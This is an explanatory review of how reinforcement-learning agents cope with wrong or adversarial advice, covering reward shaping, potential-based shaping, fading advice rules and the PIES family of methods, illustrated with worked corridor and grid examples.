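# How learning agents cope with wrong or harmful advice

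## What advice to a learning agent is, and the ways it can be bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, works out how to do a task by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number (the reward) that reflects how well things went, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Trial and error takes time, so many researchers also let the learner take advice from a person, another program that has already mastered the task, or a language model. This advice can conflict with the learner's own experience, because advisers make mistakes and some may mean harm.

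Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea of advising a learning agent to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a system meant to learn from what people told it. They report that later researchers divided the process into five steps: asking for or receiving the advice, encoding it, making it usable, adding it to what the system knows, and judging its value. Most of the trouble with bad advice arises in the fifth step.

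### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, explains the standard model to readers outside the field. At each step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the learner's job is to find the policy that brings the most reward over time.

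Suppose a learner starts each run at a junction of three corridors. One leads to a near exit, 3 steps away, with a reward of 5. Another leads to a far exit, 20 steps away, with a reward of 10. The third is also 20 steps long but ends at a blank wall, with no reward. The two long corridors look identical for the first 19 steps. The learner can turn back at any point before the end of a corridor, and the run finishes when it reaches an end.

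Which exit is better depends on how much the learner cares about delay. The usual way to represent this is a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps in the future count for γ^t of its face value. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ in several ways, including as an interest rate and as the probability of surviving another step. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the near exit is worth 5 × 0.99³, about 4.85, and walking straight to the far exit is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, about 8.18, so the far exit is better. Below a γ of about 0.96, the near exit is better, so an adviser who is more impatient than the learner can give honest advice that is wrong for the learner.

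The learner starts out with none of these numbers and has to estimate them. Many methods do so through an action value, Q(s,a): the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q-learning, a common method of this kind, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. In its plain form, the rule passes information about a reward back one step per run. If every estimate starts at zero, the first arrival at the far exit changes only the estimate at the end of the corridor, the second changes the one before it, and the estimates at the junction are unaffected until the learner has reached that exit about twenty times. The near exit affects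 them after three or four arrivals.

A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out about the others, so it also has to explore. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Random moves are a poor way to reach distant places. A learner that moved through the three corridors entirely at random would finish about 77 per cent of its runs at the near exit and under 12 per cent at the far one. Good advice could spare it much of this wandering.

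### Where advice gets in

Najar and Chetouani define advice as a teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without carrying out the task, unlike a demonstration. Some advice is general, such as an if-then rule that the adviser states once, before learning starts. Other advice depends on the learner's current situation, such as action advice, which suggests what to do in the current state, and evaluative feedback, which labels the action just taken as right or wrong. Advice can enter the learning process at four places, and where it enters matters more for what follows than its form.

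Advice can set the values with which the learner begins. Maclin and Shavlik's advice-taking learner did this in the 1990s by writing rules into the network that estimated its action values. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, use a gentler version. They have a language model write a small program that picks an action in every situation, train a copy of that program to act on what the learner can see, and measure how much reward the copy collects from each state onward. That amount becomes the starting value of every action in the state. The learner begins with estimates of which states are promising but no preference among the actions in them, so it does not directly inherit the program's wrong moves.

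Advice can also steer the choice of action. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained program suggest actions to a learner a limited number of times. The learner treated each suggestion as "a particularly lucky form of exploration": it took the action, saw what happened and updated as usual. When the learners' starting values were high, they kept trying new actions and were slow to repeat the advised ones, so the advice helped much more when starting values were low. Kadkol and Wong use advice in both ways. Their learner takes a random action with probability ε/2, the adviser's action with probability ε/2 and its own best guess otherwise. Since ε shrinks during training, so does the adviser's influence. Policy shaping treats advice as direct evidence about which action is best. Najar and Chetouani describe one such method, which converts right-or-wrong labels into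 a probability for each action and multiplies it by the probability based on the learner's own experience.

The third entry point is the reward. In reward shaping, the designer turns advice into extra reward and adds it to the task's own reward. This is simple to do but easy to get wrong, because the learner now pursues the sum. Suppose the adviser likes long corridors and the designer gives a bonus of 0.2 for every step inside one. Pacing up and down forever is then worth 19.8, while walking to the far exit is worth 11.8, including bonuses. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in the video game Kangaroo, where a learner could find near-optimal policies unaided. The researchers then added a harmless-looking rule, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", by raising the value of going up. The learner began climbing down ladders so that it could climb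 them again.

Finally, the learner may decide when to ask. In the same work, a learner that consulted an expert about the regions where it was having trouble did better at stacking blocks and learned more steadily than one without advice. Asking focuses the learner's effort where advice is most useful, but the answer can still be wrong.

### Four kinds of bad advice

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, call advice good if it names the best action more often than not and bad if it mostly points to other actions. They note that a learner generally cannot know in advance which kind it is getting. The accuracy of advice is usually measured by feedback consistency, C, the probability that a label or suggestion agrees with the best action. The corridors show that C is of little use without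 some account of how the errors are distributed.

Random errors are mistakes that the adviser makes independently each time. A single wrong step in the middle of the far corridor adds two steps, one out and one back, and lowers the value by about 2 per cent. Torrey and Taylor define a state's importance as the gap between its best and worst action values, and most gaps along a corridor are that small. If an adviser with C = 0.9 made its errors at random, a completely obedient learner would almost always reach the far exit, taking about 25 steps on average instead of 20.

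The adviser's errors can also follow a pattern. For example, it might give the right direction everywhere except at the junction, where it always points into the dead end. The corridors have 41 places where a learner can choose a direction, and the adviser is right at 40 of them, so its C is about 0.98 when counted by places. The obedient learner takes one step into the dead end, gets correct advice to turn back, returns to the junction, gets the same wrong advice, and never reaches an exit.

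Real advisers seem to make errors of both sorts. Kadkol and Wong found that programs generated by their language model sometimes walked in circles or alternated between two actions. These errors are patterned, because the program repeats them whenever the same situation recurs. To study such faults in a controlled way, they took a correct program for a task with a key, a door and a box, and replaced chosen sub-skills, such as finding the key or opening the door, with random actions. The adviser then fails in known parts of the task, but its suggestions there are random. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tried advisers that had the goal's location wrong by up to about three grid squares. Such an adviser should be reliable far from the goal and unreliable near it, though its overall error rate might look modest.

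The evidence on human advisers is thinner. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes figures from an earlier human trial on mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock its way up a slope. People who labelled actions were right 48.47 per cent of the time and gave advice on 26.86 per cent of steps. If those were plain right-or-wrong labels, random guessing would have done about as well. The paper used the two rates to set up a simulated adviser, which did not reproduce any pattern in the human mistakes. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also studied human advisers, notes that wrong advice about one moment does little lasting damage if the learner applies it only to that moment, but that errors in general advice become a major problem. That fits the corridors, since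 a general rule repeats its mistake wherever it applies.

A third kind of bad advice reliably earns a reward, but a smaller one than the learner could get. An adviser that always recommends the near exit leads the learner to a quick reward every time, so no single run looks like a failure. Satsangi and Behboudian describe how a learner that compares the adviser's average results with those of its own policy tends to find the adviser ahead for many runs, because its own policy is still poor. It may therefore keep following advice worth only a fraction of the best. In the corridors, that fraction is 59 per cent.

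The last kind is adversarial advice, which someone has chosen to make the learner do badly. The error rate is least informative here, because an adversary can be truthful when little is at stake and lie at the critical decisions. Experiments often use weaker adversaries. In Mesto and Cruz's study, a wrong adviser suggests the worst action it knows of instead of a random one, but it is still wrong at random moments, whereas a deliberate opponent would also choose when to mislead.

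### Measuring the harm

Kaelbling and colleagues warn that the common measures of learning are incompatible with one another. The same is true of measures of the damage done by bad advice. One measure is whether the learner eventually finds the best policy. They consider a guarantee of this reassuring but useless in practice, since a learner that soon settles at 99 per cent of the best performance may be preferable to one that reaches the best very late.

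The second is lost time. A learner has recovered when, after bad advice, it performs at least as well as a learner that never had any, and a claim of recovery means little without the time it took. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, analyse both. Their learner mixes the adviser's policy, with a weight β, into its own, and it can still reach optimal behaviour under a poor adviser. They measure the harm as regret, the reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Their upper bound on regret contains the factor 1 − β + ρβ, where ρ is the adviser's regret divided by that of the unadvised learning method. With β = 0.5, an adviser twice as bad as that method (ρ = 2) raises the bound by half, and a perfect one (ρ = 0) halves it. They take this to justify the intuition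 that bad teachers hurt. A higher upper bound does not prove that regret is higher, though one would expect it to be.

Another measure is the worst loss along the way. A learner can do well on the other two measures even if it did something terrible once. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case, an environment with a trap that the learner cannot leave. Once the learner is trapped, its regret grows at a constant rate for as long as it runs, and later learning doesn't help. If the third corridor ended in a pit instead of a wall, following one suggestion to go down it would trap the learner permanently.

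Regret adds up losses wherever they occur, so small repeated losses can exceed a few large ones. A learner that follows bad advice into the dead end ten times and then always takes the far exit has a total regret of about 82. A learner whose adviser keeps it at the near exit loses only 3.33 per run, but its total regret passes the first learner's on the 25th run and keeps growing. The first learner had worse individual runs but ended with the better policy, so which of them the advice harmed more depends on how many runs there are and on whether a run with no reward is tolerable.

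### Advice the learner cannot yet check

Back at the junction, the learner knows only the near exit. The adviser says "take the long corridor" and points to one of the two. This advice is unverified because the learner has not observed the result of following it and cannot infer that result from what it knows. The learner needs a way to discount bad advice without also discounting good unverified advice.

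On a single run, following the tip to the end is worthwhile on average if the chance that it is right exceeds 59 per cent (4.85 divided by 8.18). With a hundred more runs to come, one chance in seventy is enough, because a learner that finds the far exit can return to it every time. So it makes sense to follow the tip when dead ends are harmless and there are many runs. The choice is harder when runs are few, when there are many tips and most are wrong, or when there may be a pit at the end. Caution is then reasonable, and a cautious learner might turn back after ten steps without reward. It would avoid the dead end but also miss the far exit, because those ten steps are the same in both corridors.

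## The view that experience will correct bad advice

A bolder learner at the junction could follow the tip to the end of the corridor, see what reward it gets there, and use that to choose next time. Many designers of advice-taking learners rely on this idea. They use advice to set the learner's first estimates or guide its first attempts, and after that it learns from reward as usual.

### The case for trusting first

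The main advantage of relying on experience is that the learner does not have to estimate how consistent its adviser's feedback is or work out whether the errors are random, patterned or malicious. Whatever the cause of a wrong suggestion, following it brings less reward than the learner expected, and the learning rule then lowers its estimate of that action's value. A learner that tries every suggestion also never rejects good advice that it cannot yet check, as a method that filters advice in advance sometimes will. If Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table and the learner never stops trying every action, the estimates become correct whatever values they started with.

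But the correction takes time. Suppose an adviser mixes up the two long corridors, and the designer gives every step along the dead end the value it would have if the far exit lay at the end. The learner's estimate at the junction then starts at 8.18. Each arrival at the wall moves the correction back only one step. Even with α = 1, the largest learning rate, a learner that always walks to the end needs twenty arrivals before the estimate at the junction drops. It collects no reward over those twenty runs, while taking the near exit each time would have given it about 97 in total.

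Experience corrects a false recommendation because the learner acts on it, but it may never correct a false warning. If the adviser wrongly warns the learner against the far corridor, and the designer sets the values there to zero, the learner goes to the near exit every time and observes nothing that contradicts the warning. To discover the error, it would have to make nearly twenty random moves in a row, all in the right direction.

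### Rules inside the learner

Maclin and Shavlik described an early learner of this kind in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) and tested it more widely in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996). An observer watches the learner and writes instructions in a simple programming language whenever they seem useful. For example, if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the learner should move east and then north. The system turns each rule into extra units and connections in the learner's network. When the rule's conditions hold, these units become active and raise the value of the advised action. Because the rule is now stored as ordinary connection weights, Q-learning corrections can strengthen it, adjust it or gradually erase it.

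Good advice significantly increased the learner's reward at whatever stage of training it arrived, and later advice added further gains. Neither abstract mentions an experiment with deliberately wrong advice. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) cite Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis on recovery from poor advice and say only that it happens "reasonably quickly".

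Kuhlmann and colleagues kept the advice outside the learned values. Their learners played keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents for as long as possible. A separate advice unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action that a rule recommends and subtracts 2.0 from one that a rule discourages, and the learner chooses actions by the total. These amounts never fade, but the learner can "unlearn" them by adjusting the learned part until the total matches the results. If holding the ball is worth 10 and a rule adds 2, the learned part settles at 8 and the rule stops affecting the choice. The two parts may describe the game by different features, which makes rules easier to write, but the learned part can cancel a wrong rule exactly only if its features distinguish the situations where the rule applies.

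The experiments did not test this on bad advice, since all four rules of thumb the researchers tried were meant to help. They ran each rule five times. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres gave consistently better play, and two rules about passing to unguarded teammates also helped. A warning against passing along the edge of the field did not help consistently. It was the only warning among the four, but five runs are too few to show that this was the reason. Several rules together did worse than single ones, and the researchers think conflicting rules may have cancelled each other out.

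### Rules that fade

Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice About Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, gave the learner a penalty for departing from its advice and let the penalty shrink with experience. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, explain the method and test it on rules that are partly wrong. A rule states that in certain situations the value of one action should exceed the value of another by some margin. After every 25 games, the learner looks for the action values that minimise

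ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

ModelSize measures how complicated the estimates are, DataMisfit measures how far they are from what the learner has observed, and AdviceMisfit measures how far they fall short of the rules. C and μ set the weight of each term. Since μ falls during training, the learner can follow a rule closely at first, then loosely, and finally ignore it.

Torrey and colleagues gave advice to learners in a soccer game where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Most of the rules came from a learner that had mastered an easier game, keepaway, and people wrote a few more for the new game. With the passing rules from keepaway and sensible human advice about shooting, learning was significantly faster than without advice. The researchers then reversed the inequalities in the human rules, so that they told the players to pass backwards,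 to shoot from far away at a narrow angle, and to move when close to the goal. Over 25 runs, these learners did about as well as learners with no advice, so the bad rules caused no lasting loss.

This is good evidence that reward can overcome a systematic error, since the reversed rules were wrong in the same way every time. But the comparison with unadvised learners understates the damage, because the reversed advice probably also kept the learner from benefiting from some good advice. The passing rules were still in place, and in a similar test with rules from another game, transferred rules helped even without human additions.

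Fading also weakens good advice, because μ follows the same schedule whether a rule is good or bad. In an earlier experiment in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2008), learners given a sound rule about when to shoot scored more often than unadvised learners until about 1,750 games, after which both groups scored in roughly half their games. Fading did no harm there, because the advised learners had learned for themselves when to shoot by the time the rule faded. But a sound rule about a situation the learner rarely meets could fade before the learner had a chance to confirm it.

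### When reward cannot overrule the advice

Experience can correct advice only if the advice has not altered the experience. Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, turned a person's recommendations into extra reward in a robot navigation task. A large bonus could have made the robot move in loops, so they capped it at (1 − γ) times the value of the action, minus any task reward the action already earned. In the corridors, with γ = 0.99, an action worth 8.18 could earn a bonus of at most about 0.08, well below the 0.2 bonus that kept the learner pacing up and down.

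They conclude that "incorrect advice is ultimately ignored, as its effects diminish over time", but their demonstration supports a weaker claim. After one recommendation, the robot gave up the shortest path for the advised one. More experience would not have changed this, because the bonus was now part of the reward it learned from. The cap did keep the robot heading for its goal, so no loop formed when the person then recommended a step back the way it had come.

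In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) deliberately let a person's advice override the learner's own estimates. The learner follows a spoken instruction such as "right" for a set number of steps and stores it for every state it passes through. Whenever it returns to one of those states, it follows the stored advice. It keeps only the latest advice for each state, so a person can correct a mistake by giving a new instruction. Reward affects its behaviour only in states with no stored advice.

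The simulations included a failure that learning from reward would otherwise have corrected. A simulated adviser spoke on 20 per cent of steps, and the learner followed each instruction for five steps. Sometimes it was still following an instruction when it reached a state beside a wall. It stored the instruction for that state and then walked into the wall repeatedly. This learner did better in early runs than one that followed each instruction for a single step, but worse in later runs, because the simulated adviser took many runs to replace the faulty instruction. Krening and Feigh reply that a person watching would have stepped in at once, but this answer works only while someone is watching. In their study, 24 people without expertise in machine learning each trained this learner and one based on policy shaping. The participants found this learner less frustrating, and it collected more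 reward on average.

The paper's reason for letting advice override the reward is harder to dismiss. If the reward leaves out something the adviser cares about, experience can teach the learner to reject good advice. In the paper's rescue game, the shortest route takes 10 steps and scores 102, but it passes next to a radiation leak. A route that avoids the radiation takes 12 steps and scores 100. A learner that corrects advice by reward would eventually abandon the safer route to gain 2 points.

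### Copying a flawed adviser

Kadkol and Wong chose the faults in their advisers and measured how learners recovered from them. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the advice programs. They watched each program run and asked the model to correct it when it failed, about six times for the longest task, so learners never received the worst programs.

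The main experiment used the key, door and box task, in which the learner has to carry the key to a locked door, open it, put the key down and fetch the box from the next room. It receives a reward only if it finishes. Kadkol and Wong replaced one or two of the program's eight sub-skills with random actions. Random actions for picking up the key or opening the door had little effect, and the program alone still scored about 0.88, because random actions beside a key or a door often succeed. Replacing the walk to the door with random movement cut the score to about 0.56, and searching for the box at random cut it to about 0.2.

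In the first method, the learner trained to copy the program's actions from recordings of its runs before acting for itself. Kadkol and Wong had removed the failed runs. These learners began well because they reproduced the program's moves. Their scores then fell to near zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps and began to recover at about 1 million. By 2 million steps, those with one random sub-skill had reached roughly 0.4 to 0.7. When both the key pick-up and the box search were random, learners reached only about 0.2. All scores are averages over five runs.

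Several things seem to combine to produce the collapse:

1. The recordings contain only the moves that the program made. The learner has trained estimates for those moves and more or less arbitrary ones for all the others, so it prefers the program's moves, wrong ones included.
2. Only the last step of a successful run brings a reward. Training on single steps drawn at random carries that reward back one step at a time, or ten steps with an extra term that Kadkol and Wong added. Faulty programs take longer to finish, which makes rewarded steps rarer still.
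3. Once the learner acts for itself, new experience changes the estimates. They all come from one network, so a correction in one situation also shifts the estimates in others.
4. The copied behaviour disappears before the learner has found its own way to do the missing sub-skill. It then finishes few runs and gets little reward to learn from.

The need to unlearn wrong actions, which Kadkol and Wong stress, cannot be the whole explanation. The learners whose programs scored 0.88 on their own also collapsed, though later. Even on the simplest task, reaching a goal square, learners that had copied an unaltered program dipped in performance when they began to learn for themselves. Copying actions at all, right or wrong, seems to cause part of the decline.

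The adviser's declining share of the actions may add to the problem. The adviser chooses about 25 per cent of the learner's actions at the start of training and 2.5 per cent after the first fifth, which ends at about step 400,000 in a run of 2 million. The scores reach their lowest shortly afterwards. A learner that has not replaced the copied behaviour by then must choose almost all its actions itself.

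### Starting from values instead of actions

The second method is the gentler start described earlier, which sets Q(o,a) = V(o) for every action a. The learner's observation is o, and V(o) is the reward that the copy of the program collected from that point on. Learners that began this way scored near zero at first because they had no moves to imitate. Their scores then rose without collapsing and reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps on most of the versions with one random sub-skill.

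The far corridor shows why this works. Ten steps from the exit, V is 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or 9.04, and the learner starts with that value for both forward and back. Suppose it tries each once, with α = 1. Going forward leads to a place worth 9.14, which is 9.04 after discounting, so that estimate doesn't change. Going back leads to a place worth 8.95, so the estimate for back falls to 8.86. Because the learner had no earlier preference to overcome, one try of each action is enough to make it prefer going forward, even before it has reached the exit. This would work with a poor adviser too. If the program reached the exit in only half its runs, wherever it started, every value would halve and the learner would still prefer going forward.

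The values also come from better use of the recordings. Kadkol and Wong computed the reward that followed each step of each run, so a success at the end counted toward the value of every earlier step at once. They also kept the failed runs, whose outcomes correctly lower the value of the situations that led to them, although copying their actions would teach the learner to fail. It also mattered that they measured the copy instead of the program. The program could see the full state of the puzzle, so values based on its runs could have depended on information that the learner lacked.

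The adviser's mistakes carry over into this start. If the program wanders, its copy seldom goes on to collect a reward, so the values in that part of the task are low and nearly equal. A step in the right direction is then valued only slightly higher than a step in the wrong one, which probably explains the slowest cases. When the program searched for the box at random, learners caught up with the others only near the end of training, although they finished well above the program's own score of 0.2. When it also moved to the door at random, they levelled off at around 0.6, with large differences between runs. With most other combinations of two faults, learners reached high scores within 1 to 1.5 million steps.

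### What these experiments leave open

Kadkol and Wong's results are the best evidence here that a learner can outgrow a poor adviser, since several learners ended far above the programs that advised them. The results are less informative about harm. The comparison learner, which had no advice, stayed near zero throughout, and no advised learner could do noticeably worse, so the experiment could not have detected advice that was worse than none. A test of harm needs a task that the learner can solve unaided in a reasonable time, as Torrey and colleagues' soccer players could.

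The successful learners were also still taking advice from the program, which chose some of their actions. Most of its sub-skills were intact, so it could still guide them through parts of the task. Kadkol and Wong did not test the value start without this guidance, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the recovery. The faults were also easier to recover from than a fixed mistake would be, because random actions sometimes succeed by luck.

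Kadkol and Wong tested mistakes that stay the same, but only with learners that copied actions. For each of several tasks, they wrote three programs by hand for the learners to copy. The worst looked only at the square directly ahead and did not check whether it was carrying the key, so it might try the door before it had the key. On two easier tasks, learners that copied the worst program caught up within 1 million steps with those that had copied better ones. On the task with the key, the door and the box, they scored almost nothing for the first 500,000 steps and then levelled off at about 0.1, while learners that had copied the better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

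## The view that advice should be unable to change the best policy

Kadkol and Wong's learners had to earn enough reward to override what they had copied, and some had not done so by the end of training. In a stricter approach, the designer restricts the form of the advice before learning starts so that it cannot change the best policy. Even with an ignorant or hostile adviser, the learner is then still solving the right problem. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for reward shaping, where bad advice can otherwise change the problem.

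### How a bonus makes circling pay

A learner moves between two rooms, A and B. From A, it can only go to B. From B, it can go back to A or leave, which ends the run and gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor γ = 0.99, the best plan from A is to go to B and leave, which is worth 9.9. An adviser who wants to encourage progress then adds a bonus of 1 for every move from A to B. Leaving on the first visit to B is now worth 10.9. But going back and forth forever collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so the best policy is never to leave. Any bonus above about 0.2 has this effect.

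*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop. Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. Their advice was sensible, giving the learner a reward of 1 for every step right or down. But the learner got worse as training went on, because it could step right for a reward, step back for none, and repeat.

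### Paying for position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot do this. The adviser assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and the learner receives

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. It earns something when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Suppose Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Moving from A to B earns 0.99 and moving back costs 1. Since the cost comes one step later, it counts for 0.99, and the round trip earns exactly nothing. Going straight out is worth 0.99 + 0.99 × (10 − 1), which is 9.9, the same as before.

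The general proof is a cancellation. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so do the later terms. If the potentials are bounded, the last leftover term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total therefore depends only on where the learner started. The value of every action in a state changes by the same amount, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

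This argument holds even if the potentials make no sense. An adviser could put 1,000 on every step of the dead-end corridor and −1,000 on every step of the far one, and the far exit would still be the best destination. But Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the last term does not shrink to zero in a task whose runs end, so the designer must fix the potential of every end state at zero. If the adviser could put a potential of 20 on the blank wall, it would add 20 × 0.99²⁰, about 16.4, to the value of walking there, which is twice what the far exit is worth.

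Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other change to the reward except rescaling may produce a worse policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. A given bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to check.

Potentials can help without altering the best policy because they change where the learner begins. Suppose a learner starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the extra reward. Adding Φ(s) to each of its estimates cancels the shaping terms in the Q-learning rule, leaving an ordinary learner whose estimates started at Φ(s) for every action. The two learners make the same choices. Potential-based shaping is thus close to the value start that worked best for Kadkol and Wong.

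Potential-based shaping also has the same weakness as false starting values. A potential of −100 on the whole far corridor would work much like the false warning that kept a learner at the near exit. The far exit would still be the best destination, but the learner might not find it in any reasonable time.

### Advice about actions, and a proof that failed

Advice is usually about actions, and a potential over states is an awkward way to express it. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action too, so that F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). The same cancellation now leaves −Φ(s,a), which varies by action, so the learner has to correct for it by choosing the action with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

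Even then, the adviser cannot simply reward an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state, so she sets its potential to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. Ignoring discounting, the learner receives 0 − 1 = −1 for taking that action. To make this reward positive, the expert would have to raise the potentials of whatever comes next, which requires knowing where the action leads.

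Harutyunyan and colleagues had the learner work out the potentials itself. The adviser can supply any reward R†. Alongside its ordinary estimates, the learner trains a second set, Φ, on the negative of R†, and uses the current values of Φ as potentials. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s,a) is on average −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′). Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a), so the learner receives the reward the adviser intended. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the cancellation would leave only the initial potential Φ₀, so nothing would need correcting if Φ started at zero. With this method, the advice that had trapped the other learner on the grid made learning much faster than it was without advice.

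This claim is suspect because, if the settled extra reward equals the adviser's bonus, the reward again includes an arbitrary bonus, the kind that rewarded circling. Behboudian and colleagues found the error. When the learner adds up future reward from time t, the sum still contains −Φₜ, the negative of the potential at that moment, and by then Φ has moved away from zero. The original claim is therefore correct only for the first action of training. After that, the learner's estimates are biased towards whatever the adviser rewards, however long it trains.

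In a test on a 2 × 2 grid, the learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 1 from the adviser for every move away from it. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the learner did not converge to the best policy, and raising the initial exploration rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 50 per cent did not help. A learner that added Φₜ back when choosing its actions did converge. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, which is presumably why nobody had noticed the problem.

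The repair removed the benefit of advice. When the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. This happens because the learner now chooses actions using Q′ + Φₜ, and each update to this sum adds the latest change in Φ(s,a) to the ordinary correction from the task's reward. Φ learns from the negative of the advice, so it falls for recommended actions, and these changes lower the values of those actions. Once Φ stops changing, the advice has no influence left. Static potentials helped by giving the learner useful starting values, but here the potential starts at zero.

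### Advice that fades from the choice of action

Behboudian and colleagues then left the reward alone. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, also trains the two sets of estimates, Q on the task's reward and Φ on the negated advice, but they meet only when the learner picks an action. It takes the one with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each run until it reaches zero. This is nearer to policy shaping than to reward shaping. The guarantee is almost immediate, because once ξ is zero the learner is an ordinary one whose Q estimates only ever learned from the true reward. It does need to go on exploring after that point, or it may keep habits it acquired under the adviser.

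PIES found the best policy on the 2 × 2 grid with the bad adviser, and with the good one it learned somewhat faster than an unadvised learner. Good advice also sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Behboudian and colleagues did not try bad advice on these larger tasks. They also chose how quickly the advice faded to suit the adviser. On the small grid they tried fading it over 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs and reported the best schedule for each case, which was 5 runs for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. The results therefore show how well PIES works when the designer already knows whether the adviser is good. Without that knowledge, the advice still can't change the best policy in the end, but the learner would follow a bad adviser for too long on a 50-run schedule or lose a good one too soon on a 5-run schedule.

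### Three advisers on a grid

Satsangi and Behboudian tried to remove this need to know in advance. In their version, Bandit-PIES, the learner decides at the start of each run whether to follow its own estimates or the adviser's. This is a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, except that here one machine improves with use.

They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, each step subtracts 0.1 and a run stops after 2,000 steps. A good adviser rewards steps east or south, towards the goal. An opposite adviser rewards steps west or north. A friendly adviser rewards steps east, which lead to a nearer corner that gives 5 and ends the run. Based on the size of the grid, a learner that follows the advice would score about 96 with the good adviser, −200 with the opposite one and 3 with the friendly one.

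Simple exploration, using the ε-greedy rule on the average result of each option so far, works with the good adviser, whose advice scores higher than anything the learner can do unaided. It also works with the opposite adviser, since −200 is the lowest possible score. But following the friendly adviser scores 3, while an untrained learner wanders until the time limit and scores −200, so the rule gives the learner's own policy very little practice. Runs that follow the adviser don't make up for this, because they go along one edge of the grid and stop long before the goal.

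A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how long this can last. One option always pays 0.5 on average. The other starts near zero and improves by 0.01 each time the learner picks it, up to a ceiling of 0.95 in the most favourable case. Its average payout over all tries passes 0.5 only after about 100 tries. A learner that picks at random on 10 per cent of runs tries the worse-looking option on 5 per cent of them, so it would need about 2,000 runs for that average to pass 0.5, but the experiment lasted 1,000.

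Satsangi and Behboudian propose three algorithms that allow for improvement:

- Lazy PIES (LPIES) follows each option on half the runs until the adviser's average falls below the learner's own, then drops the adviser for good.
- Racing PIES (RPIES) also splits the runs equally, but fits a curve that can only rise to the past results of each option and projects it over the remaining runs. It drops the adviser when the most optimistic projection for the adviser is below the most pessimistic one for the learner's own policy. It never drops the learner's own policy.
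- UCB-PIES (UPIES) uses the same projections and always follows the option with the more optimistic one, so it does not have to split the runs equally.

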